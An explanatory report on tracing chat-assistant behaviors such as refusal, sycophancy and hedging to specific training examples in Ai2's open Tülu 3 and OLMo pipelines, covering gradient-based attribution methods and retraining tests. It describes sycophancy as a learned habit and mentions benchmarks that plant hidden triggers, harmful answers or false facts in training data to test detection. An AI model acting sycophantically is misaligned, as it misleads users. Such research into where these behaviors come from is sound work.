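# Tracing assistant behaviors to training examples in fully open post-training runs

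## What is released in a fully open post-training run?

A chat assistant starts as a language model, a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. At that point it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant in a second, much shorter phase called post-training. Many of the habits users notice take their final form in this phase, such as refusing some requests, agreeing too readily with the user (sycophancy), hedging, and breaking answers into headings and bullet points. Training data attribution is the study of which training examples produced a given behavior.

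People outside the company that built an assistant usually can't trace its behaviors to training examples, because the post-training data is private. In November 2024, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) noted that none of the fifty highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. The main exception is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that has published the data, code and intermediate models for three post-training pipelines: Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Most of what researchers know about tracing assistant behaviors through a realistic run comes from these three.

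### The stages of training

A model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and a label such as "7B" gives their count (seven billion). Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on them. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training example affects the model only through its gradient, which is why many tracing methods start from gradients. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given point in training.

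Pretraining comes first and takes by far the longest. It trains the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, to give the true next token a high probability. Mid-training has the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully selected mixture with more mathematics, reference works and question-answer text.

Post-training in the Ai2 pipelines then has three stages:

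- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but it normally counts only the tokens of the answer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model itself.
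- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no example answers. The model writes its own, a program checks them, and training reinforces those that pass. In Tülu 3 a correct answer earned a reward of 10 and a wrong one nothing, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Ai2's runs update all the weights. Researchers who want to repeat part of a run on a smaller budget often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so the result is a different training run from the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights (16.8 million numbers), LoRA might add two matrices of 4,096 by 16, which together hold about 131,000 numbers.

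### Three pipelines

**Tülu 3** covers post-training only. Ai2 started from Llama 3.1 and trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The release includes the checkpoint after each of the three training stages, the datasets for each stage, the training code and the evaluation suite. Meta has published Llama 3.1's weights but not its pretraining data, so a behavior that Llama 3.1 already had cannot be traced to the examples that produced it.

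The SFT set contains 939,344 prompts with answers. Lambert and colleagues surveyed public datasets, reviewed them one by one, and kept those with clear licenses and useful variety. The set includes 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with OpenAI's models, and 9,500 examples written by paid annotators. Where public data fell short, they had GPT-4o write new prompts. To vary these prompts, they asked for each one from the viewpoint of a different invented person, drawing on about 250,000 personas.

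The team generally kept an existing answer to a prompt if a human or a leading model had written it, and otherwise had GPT-4o write a new one. They wrote the answers to 24 prompts by hand and repeated each ten times. They also removed answers that mentioned particular models or their developers. Mathematics makes up more than a third of the examples in the final mixture. The three datasets on safety and noncompliance, the most obvious places to look for the source of refusal behaviors, contribute 110,983 examples, or about 12 percent. One of the three, CoCoNot, includes harmless prompts that resemble ones the model should decline, and Lambert and colleagues found that these helped reduce excessive refusals.

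**OLMo 2** extends the same openness to pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the full pretraining and mid-training data, the code, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. A 1B model came later. Post-training uses the Tülu 3 recipe with a stronger preference for permissive licenses. The 7B and 13B models share an SFT set of 939,104 prompts.

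For the 1B and 32B models, Ai2 revised that set to 866,138 prompts. One revision removed synthetic instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, because the team had noticed a correlation between those instructions and models making up cutoff dates for their own knowledge and opening answers with "As an AI language model...". The developers happened to notice this correlation, and the rest of this report covers methods that attempt to trace behaviors to training data systematically.

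**OLMo 3** is the largest of the three releases. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published what *Olmo 3* calls the "model flow", which is every stage, checkpoint and data point between the raw text and the finished model. They trained several variants from base models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The Think models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and a research series called RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. The post-training data, called Dolci, has separate SFT, preference and reinforcement-learning sets for Think and Instruct. The SFT set for Think includes synthetic examples with long reasoning traces. Ai2 added examples of function calling, in which the model hands a task to an outside program, to the SFT set for Instruct.

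The OLMo 3 reinforcement-learning stage also covers more kinds of tasks than its predecessors did. Tülu 3 used 29,946 prompts, about half mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. OLMo 3 adds code and general chat, where a program cannot always determine whether an answer is right.

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 3 7B Instruct |
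|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | unpublished (Llama 3.1) | published | published |
| SFT examples | 939,344 | 939,104 | about 2.15 million |
| Preference pairs | 271,409 | about 366,700 | about 260,000 |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 29,946 | same kinds as Tülu 3 | about 170,000 |
| Source of the preferences | mostly GPT-4o's grades | GPT-4o's grades | about half delta learning, half a judge |

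The training stages overlap in content. OLMo 2's mid-training mixture contains 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and the Tülu 3 SFT set also includes a sample of FLAN. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in OLMo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. An assistant-like habit in the final model may therefore have begun before post-training. Researchers can check this for the OLMo models, but for Tülu 3 they can examine only the finished Llama base model.

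### Two ways to make a preference pair

Preference data used to come from people comparing answers, but in these pipelines language models produce nearly all of it, in two quite different ways.

The first, which Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 share, adapts the procedure used to build an earlier dataset, UltraFeedback. It starts with a pool of models of various families and sizes (20 of them for OLMo 2). In Tülu 3, four models drawn at random from the pool answer each prompt. GPT-4o then rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from those with lower averages. For some prompts, one of the answers comes from the model being trained or an earlier version of it. Lambert and colleagues found that including these answers improved results.

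A pair made this way records a judge's verdict on two particular texts, either of which may come from a strong or a weak model. The verdict is an average over four qualities, so the dataset does not show which of them decided a given pair. A flattering answer can rate higher than the other on helpfulness but lower on honesty.

The one exception in Tülu 3 is a set of 19,890 preference pairs in its 8B mixture. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to loosen one of its constraints, and the answer to the looser prompt became the rejected answer to the original. The intended lesson of these pairs is known exactly, because the rejected answer breaks a constraint that the chosen answer follows.

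The second way is delta learning, which needs no judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took every chosen answer from one small model, such as Qwen 2.5 3B, and every rejected answer from a still smaller one in the same family, such as Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The method assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better, and it tolerates the exceptions. Starting from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and using the same prompts as Tülu 3, they matched Tülu 3's average over eleven benchmarks without the GPT-4o grading, which the paper estimates cost about $10,000.

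Geng and colleagues propose that a model can improve by learning to prefer answers no better than its own because DPO picks up the difference between the two answers and extends it further than either answer does. They demonstrated the effect with bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion weights wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning it directly on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

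A search of the chosen answers for text full of headings would have found nothing unusual, since each had fewer headings than the model already produced. The cause was the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, so a tracing method that scores only the chosen answers would miss it.

OLMo 3 uses delta learning with a far wider gap between the two models. Qwen3-32B writes the chosen answers, and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size, writes the rejected ones. The preference set for the Instruct models combines about 125,000 delta pairs with about 125,000 pairs that a language-model judge graded and about 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Ettinger and colleagues also adjusted answer lengths in this set to encourage brevity.

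A model can learn unwanted behaviors from the two halves of the set in different ways. In a judged pair, the judge has to fail to penalize the unwanted behavior or rate it favorably. In the delta half, any consistent difference between the two Qwen models becomes part of the training signal, whether or not anyone intended it. The difference may be in accuracy, tone, or readiness to refuse or agree.

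### The size of a post-training run

Retraining is the most direct way to test whether some examples caused a behavior, and it is practical only because post-training is so much smaller than pretraining. The pretraining mixture for OLMo 2 contains 3.08 billion documents. Pretraining the 7B model took roughly 930,000 steps, covering 3.9 trillion tokens from that mixture in batches of about 4.2 million. SFT for Tülu 3 8B took about 14,700 steps, covering 939,344 examples twice in batches of 128. DPO took about 2,100 steps to cover its preference pairs once.

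The gap in computing time is even wider. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model in 6 hours on 32 GPUs (192 GPU-hours) and the DPO model in 10 hours on 8 GPUs (80 GPU-hours). A single machine with eight GPUs could repeat both stages in about a day and a half at the same efficiency. At the training speed that Ettinger and colleagues report for their 7B model, one pass over its 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens takes around 214,000 GPU-hours, hundreds of times as many as the two Tülu 3 stages combined.

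Reinforcement learning uses the most compute in post-training. The RLVR run for Tülu 3 8B lasted 65 hours on 8 GPUs, or 520 GPU-hours, nearly twice as much as SFT and DPO together. The gap is wider for the 32B Think model of OLMo 3. One SFT run took about 9,200 GPU-hours, while Ai2's later extension of the reinforcement learning took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Before that extension, post-training had lasted about 9 days, compared with about 47 for the base stages, whose main pretraining phase alone took some 977,000 GPU-hours. The compute required for reinforcement learning probably helps explain why most retraining experiments concern SFT and DPO.

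Groups outside Ai2 can also carry out such runs. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) repeated all three stages of OLMo 3 7B Instruct on a cluster of 32 older-generation GPUs, using 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 prompts. They did not have to run the stages in sequence, because they could start the DPO and reinforcement-learning runs from Ai2's checkpoints.

### What the weights alone leave out

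Many companies publish only a model's final weights. Walsh and colleagues argue that such releases cannot support many kinds of research into how models behave. Tracing a behavior to training examples requires the training data, because every attribution method ranks candidate examples from it. Researchers also need the data to remove a suspect example and train again.

Membership inference, which tests a model to judge whether it was trained on a given text, barely works at realistic scale, so it is a poor way to recover the list from the model. Zhang and colleagues held back 250 examples for each of four tasks at every stage of their OLMo 3 runs, then tried twelve detection methods on the resulting models. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a true training example above one the model never saw, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best method averaged 0.529. The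 amount of training data explains much of this poor performance. One common method scored 0.80 on a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples and 0.50 on one fine-tuned on 100,000.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results on OLMo 2, with an average AUC of 0.68 for the best methods across pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Much of that success came from curated mathematics problems, which are far easier to detect than other text. These methods can only judge texts that the investigator already has. Even a perfect method would show only that an example was in the data, not whether it affected the behavior in question.

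Intermediate checkpoints matter almost as much as the data because they show when a behavior changed. Tülu 3 8B scored 93.1 on Ai2's safety benchmarks after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Most of the drop came during DPO, so the search for a cause can start with the 271,409 preference pairs used in that stage. A researcher with only the final weights could measure only the last score. Methods that compute gradients at several points along a run also need these checkpoints.

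Few other releases are this complete. Of the open models Shi and colleagues considered for their benchmark, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 gave complete access to the data from all three phases. Ettinger and colleagues also count Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open, but studies tracing refusal and sycophancy have focused on Ai2's pipelines.

Even these releases have gaps. GPT-4o wrote a large share of the Tülu 3 answers and graded most of the preference pairs, and OpenAI has not published its training data. A turn of phrase can therefore be traced to GPT-4o's answers, but not to the data GPT-4o learned it from. The reinforcement-learning datasets contain prompts and the means to check answers, but not the answers the model trained on. The model generated those during the run, and a repeat would produce different ones.

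The released model also depends on chance and selection. Ai2 trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with five random seeds and the 70B model with three, and kept the best of each. The 70B runs used identical data, but their average benchmark scores ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. An experimenter who removes some examples, retrains once and sees that average shift by two points cannot yet tell whether removing the examples caused the shift.

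## What does it mean for a training example to cause a behavior, and how is that tested?

An attribution claim compares the trained model with the one that the same training run would have produced without a certain example. If the two behave differently, the example caused the difference. Nobody has trained the second model, so an attribution method has to estimate how it would behave. Researchers can check the estimate by retraining without the example.

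Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe a training run with four symbols:

- *w* is a list of data weights, one for each training example. (They are unrelated to the weights inside the model.) A data weight of 1 counts the example as usual, 0 leaves it out, and 2 counts its loss twice.
- *A* is the training algorithm, which turns a list of data weights into a trained model. It covers everything except the data, such as the starting checkpoint and the learning rate.
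- φ is the target measurement, which turns a model into a single number that stands for the behavior.
- *f*(*w*) = φ(*A*(*w*)) is the number that results from training with data weights *w* and then measuring the model.

The effect of an example is *f* with every data weight at 1, minus *f* with that example's weight at 0 and the rest unchanged. Most gradient methods instead compute influence scores, which estimate the slope of *f* as an example's weight moves slightly away from 1, and they approximate removal by extending that slope to a weight of 0. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, treat removing data, reweighting it and replacing it with other data as distinct counterfactuals, so a good estimate for one does not carry over to the others. For example, slightly increasing the weight of Tülu 3's safety examples could leave refusal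 unchanged even if deleting them all would eliminate it.

### Causes and look-alikes

A quicker way to connect an output to training data is to search the data for text that resembles or supports it. Matlin and colleagues call this corroborative attribution and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which identifies the data that caused the output. The two can give different results. If an OLMo model declines a request with a sentence that also occurs in its SFT data, that occurrence may have had no effect, because thousands of other refusals trained the same behavior.

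*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method can be worse at finding the training examples that state a fact, yet better at finding examples whose removal lowers the model's accuracy. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset in which ten examples supported each of 285 facts, among 5,000 irrelevant ones. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, ranked 87 percent of the supporting examples in its top fifty, while LESS, which compares gradients, found only 4 percent. The team then removed the ten top-ranked examples and retrained. The model still got 39 percent of the facts right after removal by BM25, but only 29 percent after removal by LESS. The experiment has no figure for random removal, so it supports only the comparison between the two rankings.

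### Turning a behavior into a number

Refusal is a pattern across many possible answers, while φ has to be one number. A common solution is to write two reference answers to each test prompt, one that refuses and one that complies, and to ask how much more probable the model finds the refusal:

φ = average over prompts of [log p(refusal | prompt) − log p(compliant answer | prompt)]

Suppose the log-probabilities for a prompt are −12 for the refusal and −15 for the compliant answer. The difference is 3, so the refusal is about 20 times as probable. If an edit to the data reduces the difference to 1, the refusal is about 2.7 times as probable. For sycophancy, the prompt can be a conversation in which the user disputes a correct answer, and φ is the log-probability of a reply that gives in minus that of a reply that stands by the answer.

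Subtracting one answer's log-probability from the other's cancels changes that affect both equally, such as a general shift toward polite prose. Some studies don't subtract. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied abstention, the habit of declining questions that have no reliable answer. It used only the log-probability of the declining answers to 300 such questions, divided by each answer's length so that long answers would not dominate.

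The more natural measurement is a judged rate. The researcher samples many free-form answers and has a person or another model decide how many are refusals. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 120 prompts and had GPT-5-mini score them for harmfulness. A judged rate is close to what users experience, but gradient methods cannot use it directly. They need a φ that changes smoothly with the model's weights, and a judged rate is computed from sampled text and a judge's decisions.

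Replacing the refusal rate with a difference in log-probabilities, φ, loses a lot of information. A log-probability of −12 is a probability of about six in a million, so the model will almost never write that exact refusal. φ can therefore fall while the model keeps refusing just as often with different wording. φ also doesn't account for answers that partly comply, or that refuse and then help.

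Attribution scores also depend on the choice of reference answers. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that no single answer can represent sycophancy, and that scores based on one answer tend to be higher for training examples that share its wording. Jiao and colleagues searched for a few dozen unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. They scored each ranking by its AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one. On one dataset, five gradient methods scored 0.999 or more when the reference answers came from the same source as the hidden examples, but all five scored below 0.01 when the reference answers were unsafe answers the model itself had written.

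Researchers therefore tend to rank examples with a smooth φ and check the result with a judged rate, as Luo and colleagues did. When an edit fails to change the rate, it also helps to compute φ on the retrained model. If φ changed as predicted, the ranking worked but φ was a poor proxy for the behavior.

### This model or the average model

Ai2's runs with several seeds showed that the same data can produce different models, because the seed changes the order of the examples and sometimes the starting weights. The question "Would the model refuse less without these examples?" can therefore be about one particular model, such as the released OLMo 2 7B, or about the average behavior of models trained with the same recipe and different seeds.

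Ilyas and Engstrom make the distinction precise by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts: the squared gap between the prediction and the average of *f* over seeds, and the variance of *f* between seeds. A better method can reduce only the first, because the data do not determine how *f* varies between seeds. If φ averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, even a perfect prediction of the average will typically miss a given run by about 0.3, which may well exceed the effect of any single example.

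Fixing the seed and the data order removes the second part. *A* then always returns the same model for the same *w*, so the question about this one model has an exact answer. An auditor who wants to know why a released model misbehaves needs that answer, while a developer deciding whether to keep a data source in the next run needs the average. Someone who could predict individual runs perfectly could obtain the average by repeating the prediction over many seeds, but a prediction of the average is not enough to predict a particular run.

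Setting an example's data weight to 0 removes its effect on training and leaves every other example in its original batch. Deleting the example from the file and reshuffling the rest changes nearly every batch, so the result mixes the effect of removing the example with the effect of a new order. Luo and colleagues kept the order fixed in all their runs for this reason. Most published experiments on post-training use only one retrained model per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little.

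### Why the effects of a group don't add up

Suppose two nearly identical examples both teach a model to refuse a certain request, and either is enough.

| Examples in the training set | φ |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| Only the first | 3 |
| Only the second | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either of the two examples alone doesn't change φ, so each has an effect of zero, but removing both lowers φ by 3. Examples can also depend on each other. If φ were 3 with both and 0 in every other case, removing either one would lower φ by 3. Their individual effects would sum to 6, twice the effect of removing both.

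Post-training data is highly redundant. For example, each of Tülu 3's handwritten answers appears ten times, so removing one copy leaves nine. Measuring the effect of each example separately could therefore show almost no effect on refusal, even though the safety data as a whole is responsible for it.

Standard influence methods score a group by adding up the scores of its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for every pair of members. Let *u*ᵢ be the shift in the model's weights that the method associates with example *i*, and let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of the measured quantity φ, which describes how φ curves around the trained weights. The correction for removing a group is the sum of *u*ᵢᵀ*Hu*ⱼ over all *i* and *j* in the group, divided by 2*N*², where *N* is the number of training examples.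 When φ is a loss, the term for a pair is typically positive if both examples shift the weights in similar directions and negative if they shift them in opposing directions.

For a simple two-class classifier, Heo and colleagues prove that similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels strengthen each other because they mark the boundary between the classes. Tülu 3 includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which are a rough counterpart to the second case in refusal data, although the proof does not extend to free text.

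The corrected estimate was tested on six small models by removing groups of similar examples, retraining, and comparing the results with the predictions. It had the highest rank correlation every time, exceeding the plain sum's by up to 0.67. It was also used to choose 5 percent of a pool of 270,000 instruction examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting models averaged 66.9 over seven tests, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the plain sum, which had picked many redundant examples.

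The correction still starts from the shifts for individual examples. When a model fits two duplicates so well that their gradients are close to zero, both shifts and the term for the pair are also close to zero. Finding the duplicates' joint effect would require removing both and retraining.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions about many groups at once. Ilyas and Engstrom compute it as follows:

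1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1 percent.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure φ.
3. Have the attribution method predict φ for each subset without training. Most methods start from φ for the full data and subtract the scores of the missing examples.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted φ and by actual φ, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

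Take a training set with four examples, A to D, whose influence scores are 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and a model whose φ is 3.0 after training on all four. Five subsets each leave out two examples:

| Left out | Predicted φ | Actual φ | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| B, D | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4 | 5 |
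| C, D | 3.1 | 2.7 | 5 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 1 in four rows, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8. A perfect method would score 1, and guessing would average 0.

LDS uses only the order of the predicted changes, so a method gets the same score even if its predictions are all ten times too small. LDS is also a weak test of predictions about the groups an investigator most wants to remove. A random 1 percent of an SFT set contains about 1 percent of the refusals, along with many math examples, while the examples suspected in a real investigation are a concentrated set from the top of the ranking. A method could order random subsets well and still mispredict the effect of removing that set.

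The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. Jiao and colleagues note that LDS takes hundreds of retrainings. Repeating SFT and DPO a hundred times for Tülu 3 8B would take about 27,000 GPU-hours. Researchers have mostly computed LDS for small models and short runs. For example, Ilyas and Engstrom report a score near 1 for their own method on the fine-tuning of a model with 2 billion weights.

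Some studies therefore check one attribution method against another. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trained a small, fast model to reproduce gradient-based scores on a sample of OLMo 3's Dolci data, and judged it mainly by how closely its ranking matched the gradient-based one. A close match shows that the fast model is a good substitute for the gradient method, but the substitute will also reproduce any errors the gradient method makes about what caused a behavior.

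### Retraining on edited data

For a single behavior, a researcher can skip the random subsets and edit the top-ranked examples. The simplest edit is to remove them. The researcher also needs a control run with the same number of random examples removed, because a smaller dataset or a different training run can change the behavior on its own.

Luo and colleagues ranked SFT examples by their predicted influence on refusal in OLMo 2 7B, edited a small share of the data, and retrained. The unmodified model scored 0.841 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Deleting the examples predicted to promote refusal most lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806, so the first drop alone doesn't show that the ranking worked.

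A failed removal test is hard to interpret because the ranking may be wrong, the remaining data may produce the same behavior, or whole examples may be too coarse a unit. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which dropping the top-ranked 10 percent of pretraining documents cut toxicity by no more than 10 percent. The scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Suppressing particular tokens reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

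Changing what the selected examples teach is a stronger edit than removing them. In preference data, researchers can swap the labels so that the rejected answer becomes the chosen one. At the start of DPO, when the model is still identical to the reference model, a swapped pair pushes the model equally hard in the opposite direction. Swapping should therefore have roughly twice the effect of removal early in training. It also keeps the prompts and the number of pairs the same. Goodfire applied both edits to the same ranked pairs from the OLMo 2 preference data, and swapping changed the behavior more.

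SFT examples have no labels to swap, but a researcher can rewrite their answers. When Luo and colleagues replaced the answers in the top-ranked examples with ones that discouraged refusal, the HarmBench score fell to 0.416. Rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631, so the ranking accounts only for the further drop to 0.416. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the ranking made almost no difference (0.334 against 0.346).

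Swapping and rewriting don't show whether the original data caused the behavior, because enough pairs that reward refusal will make a model refuse more, whatever made it comply in the first place. A large effect shows that changing these examples is a good way to change the behavior. Removal is closer to the counterfactual definition because it adds no new training signal.

Adding examples back tests whether they are sufficient. The researcher starts with a dataset that does not produce the behavior, adds the suspected examples, and trains again, ideally alongside a run with the same number of random additions. This test can detect redundant causes that removal misses. In the example with two duplicates, adding either one to a set with neither raises φ from 0 to 3. But the result depends on the rest of the data, and examples that are sufficient in a small set may make no difference in the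 full mixture.

All these tests leave the true causes unknown, so a researcher cannot tell how many a method missed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) addresses this by adding harmful answers, hidden triggers or false facts to a dataset and counting how many of the planted examples a method ranks at the top. Kowal and colleagues built datasets that were half harmless examples and half misaligned ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They checked the rankings against the labels and by retraining, and found that some misaligned examples did more harm than others. An example's label, which records its source, is therefore only a rough guide to its effect.

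A method that cannot find planted data is unlikely to work on natural data. Success with planted data is weaker evidence that a method will work on natural data, because planted examples usually come from one source and differ sharply from the rest of the training data. A habit such as hedging may come from slight tendencies across hundreds of thousands of ordinary answers, with no distinct subset responsible for it.

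### What DATE-LM found

The experiment with the 285 facts comes from DATE-LM, a benchmark in which Jiao and colleagues compare attribution methods with simpler alternatives. It covers selecting useful training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method did best on every task, and simple methods often matched or beat methods that need more compute.

In one selection test, each method picked 10,000 examples from 200,000 in the unfiltered Tülu 3 pool to improve Llama 3.1 8B on a particular exam. Across three exams, random selection averaged 61.8 and LESS averaged 61.2. RDS+, which compares the model's internal activations and needs no gradients, averaged 63.0.

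The toxicity task matters most for tracing refusal. It mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, and in a harder version Jiao and colleagues added 66 to 121 safe refusals of similar requests. On the 8B model, the AUPRC of LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372, while that of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The gradient methods had ranked many refusals among the causes of unsafe behavior, although refusals teach the opposite. Their rankings depended more on the topic and style of the examples than on whether the answers complied or refused.

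To test fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues planted false facts in training answers, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada", so that word overlap alone would not identify the planted examples. On the 8B model, a method that compares the direction of gradients and one that compares activations each ranked 63 percent of the planted examples in the top fifty. But after retraining without the gradient method's top ten examples for each entity, the model repeated the false fact 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent after retraining without the activation method's top ten.

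The retraining results for toxicity are harder to interpret. The 8B model gave fully harmful answers to 86 percent of XSTest prompts before the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest were removed, and to 72 percent after. Removing WildGuard's top 30 left the rate at 86 percent, although WildGuard was much better at recognizing the unsafe examples. On JailbreakBench, the activation method had identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but the harmful rate rose from 60 to 74 percent after its top 30 were removed. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of sampled answers, which does not average out differences between training runs.

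## How do gradients score a supervised example or a preference pair?

Measuring the effect of every example in Tülu 3's SFT set by leaving it out and retraining would take 939,344 training runs. Gradient methods estimate these effects from a few passes through the data. They can do this because each training step moves the weights in a known direction, and the gradient of the target measurement φ shows how φ changes with a small move in any direction.

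### One training step

Suppose a training step uses a single example *z*. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest kind of training, the step adds η*u* to the model's weights θ. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size. The update direction *u* is the negative gradient of the example's loss, so for an SFT example it points toward weights that make the example's answer more probable.

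Over a small enough step, φ changes almost linearly. Each weight contributes the distance it moved times the rate at which φ changes with that weight, and the total is

change in φ ≈ η × (∇φ · *u*)

where ∇φ is the gradient of φ and the dot means a dot product: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights and φ measures its tendency to refuse. At the current weights, ∇φ = (0.6, −0.2), so φ rises when the first weight increases or the second decreases.

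| Example | Update direction | Dot product with ∇φ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.28 |
| B | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.28 |
| C | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.24 |

For A, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × 0.1 = 0.28. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A raises φ by about 0.0028 and a step on B lowers it by the same amount. A scores slightly higher than C as a cause of refusal. The formula does not use the examples' subject matter, so a mathematics problem could score higher than a refusal if its gradient happened to change the weights in a way that raised φ more.

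### Adding up the steps: TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended this reasoning to a whole training run in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Their method, TracIn, tracks the loss on a test example. In the idealized version, the run trains on one example at a time, and each example gets credit for the change in test loss at the steps that used it. These credits add up exactly to the total change in test loss over the run.

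That version requires choosing the test example before training starts, so TracIn instead approximates each change with the dot product. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978.

In real runs, each step follows the average gradient of a batch, so the gradient of each of the batch's *b* examples is weighted by 1/*b*. Every example in Tülu 3's SFT set appeared in two batches of 128, so its TracIn score would be the sum of two dot products, each multiplied by the learning rate at that step and divided by 128.

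Computing those dot products exactly requires the weights at every step. At 16 gigabytes per copy, the 14,700 steps of the 8B run would fill about 235 terabytes. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a handful of saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and scores each example as if training had visited it at every one:

score(*z*) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇φ(θᵢ) · *u*(*z*, θᵢ)

The choice of checkpoints affects the result. In the digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum more closely than the last checkpoint did, because the loss had flattened by the end and the gradients were small. Pruthi and colleagues also mislabeled a tenth of the images in a standard photo dataset and used TracInCP to look for them. It found more of the mislabeled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the mislabeled trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned these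 classes at different times. A behavior that appears halfway through post-training could leave little trace in the final checkpoint's gradients.

TracIn assigns credit to examples for a training run that took place, rather than predicting what would happen if an example were removed. Removing one of two duplicate refusals may change nothing, yet TracInCP gives both the same positive score. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the two copies together did matter. The score also omits the effect of a step on *z* on every later gradient, through the weights it changes. Accounting for that effect would require differentiating through all the steps of the run.

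### The optimizer can reverse a ranking

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, calls TracIn's idealized setting of one-example batches and plain SGD unrealistic. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that sets a separate step size for each weight. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A gradient of a given size therefore moves a weight further if that weight's gradients are usually small than if they are usually large.

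Suppose gradients for the second weight in the example are usually a tenth the size of those for the first. Adam then scales up the second coordinate of every update tenfold relative to the first, while ∇φ stays the same.

| Example | Rescaled update | Dot product with SGD | Dot product with Adam's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| B | (−0.4, 2.0) | −0.28 | −0.64 |
| C | (0.3, −3.0) | 0.24 | 0.78 |

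C now scores almost eight times as high as A. An investigator who ranked the examples with plain gradients and removed A would have removed the wrong example, even though every gradient was correct.

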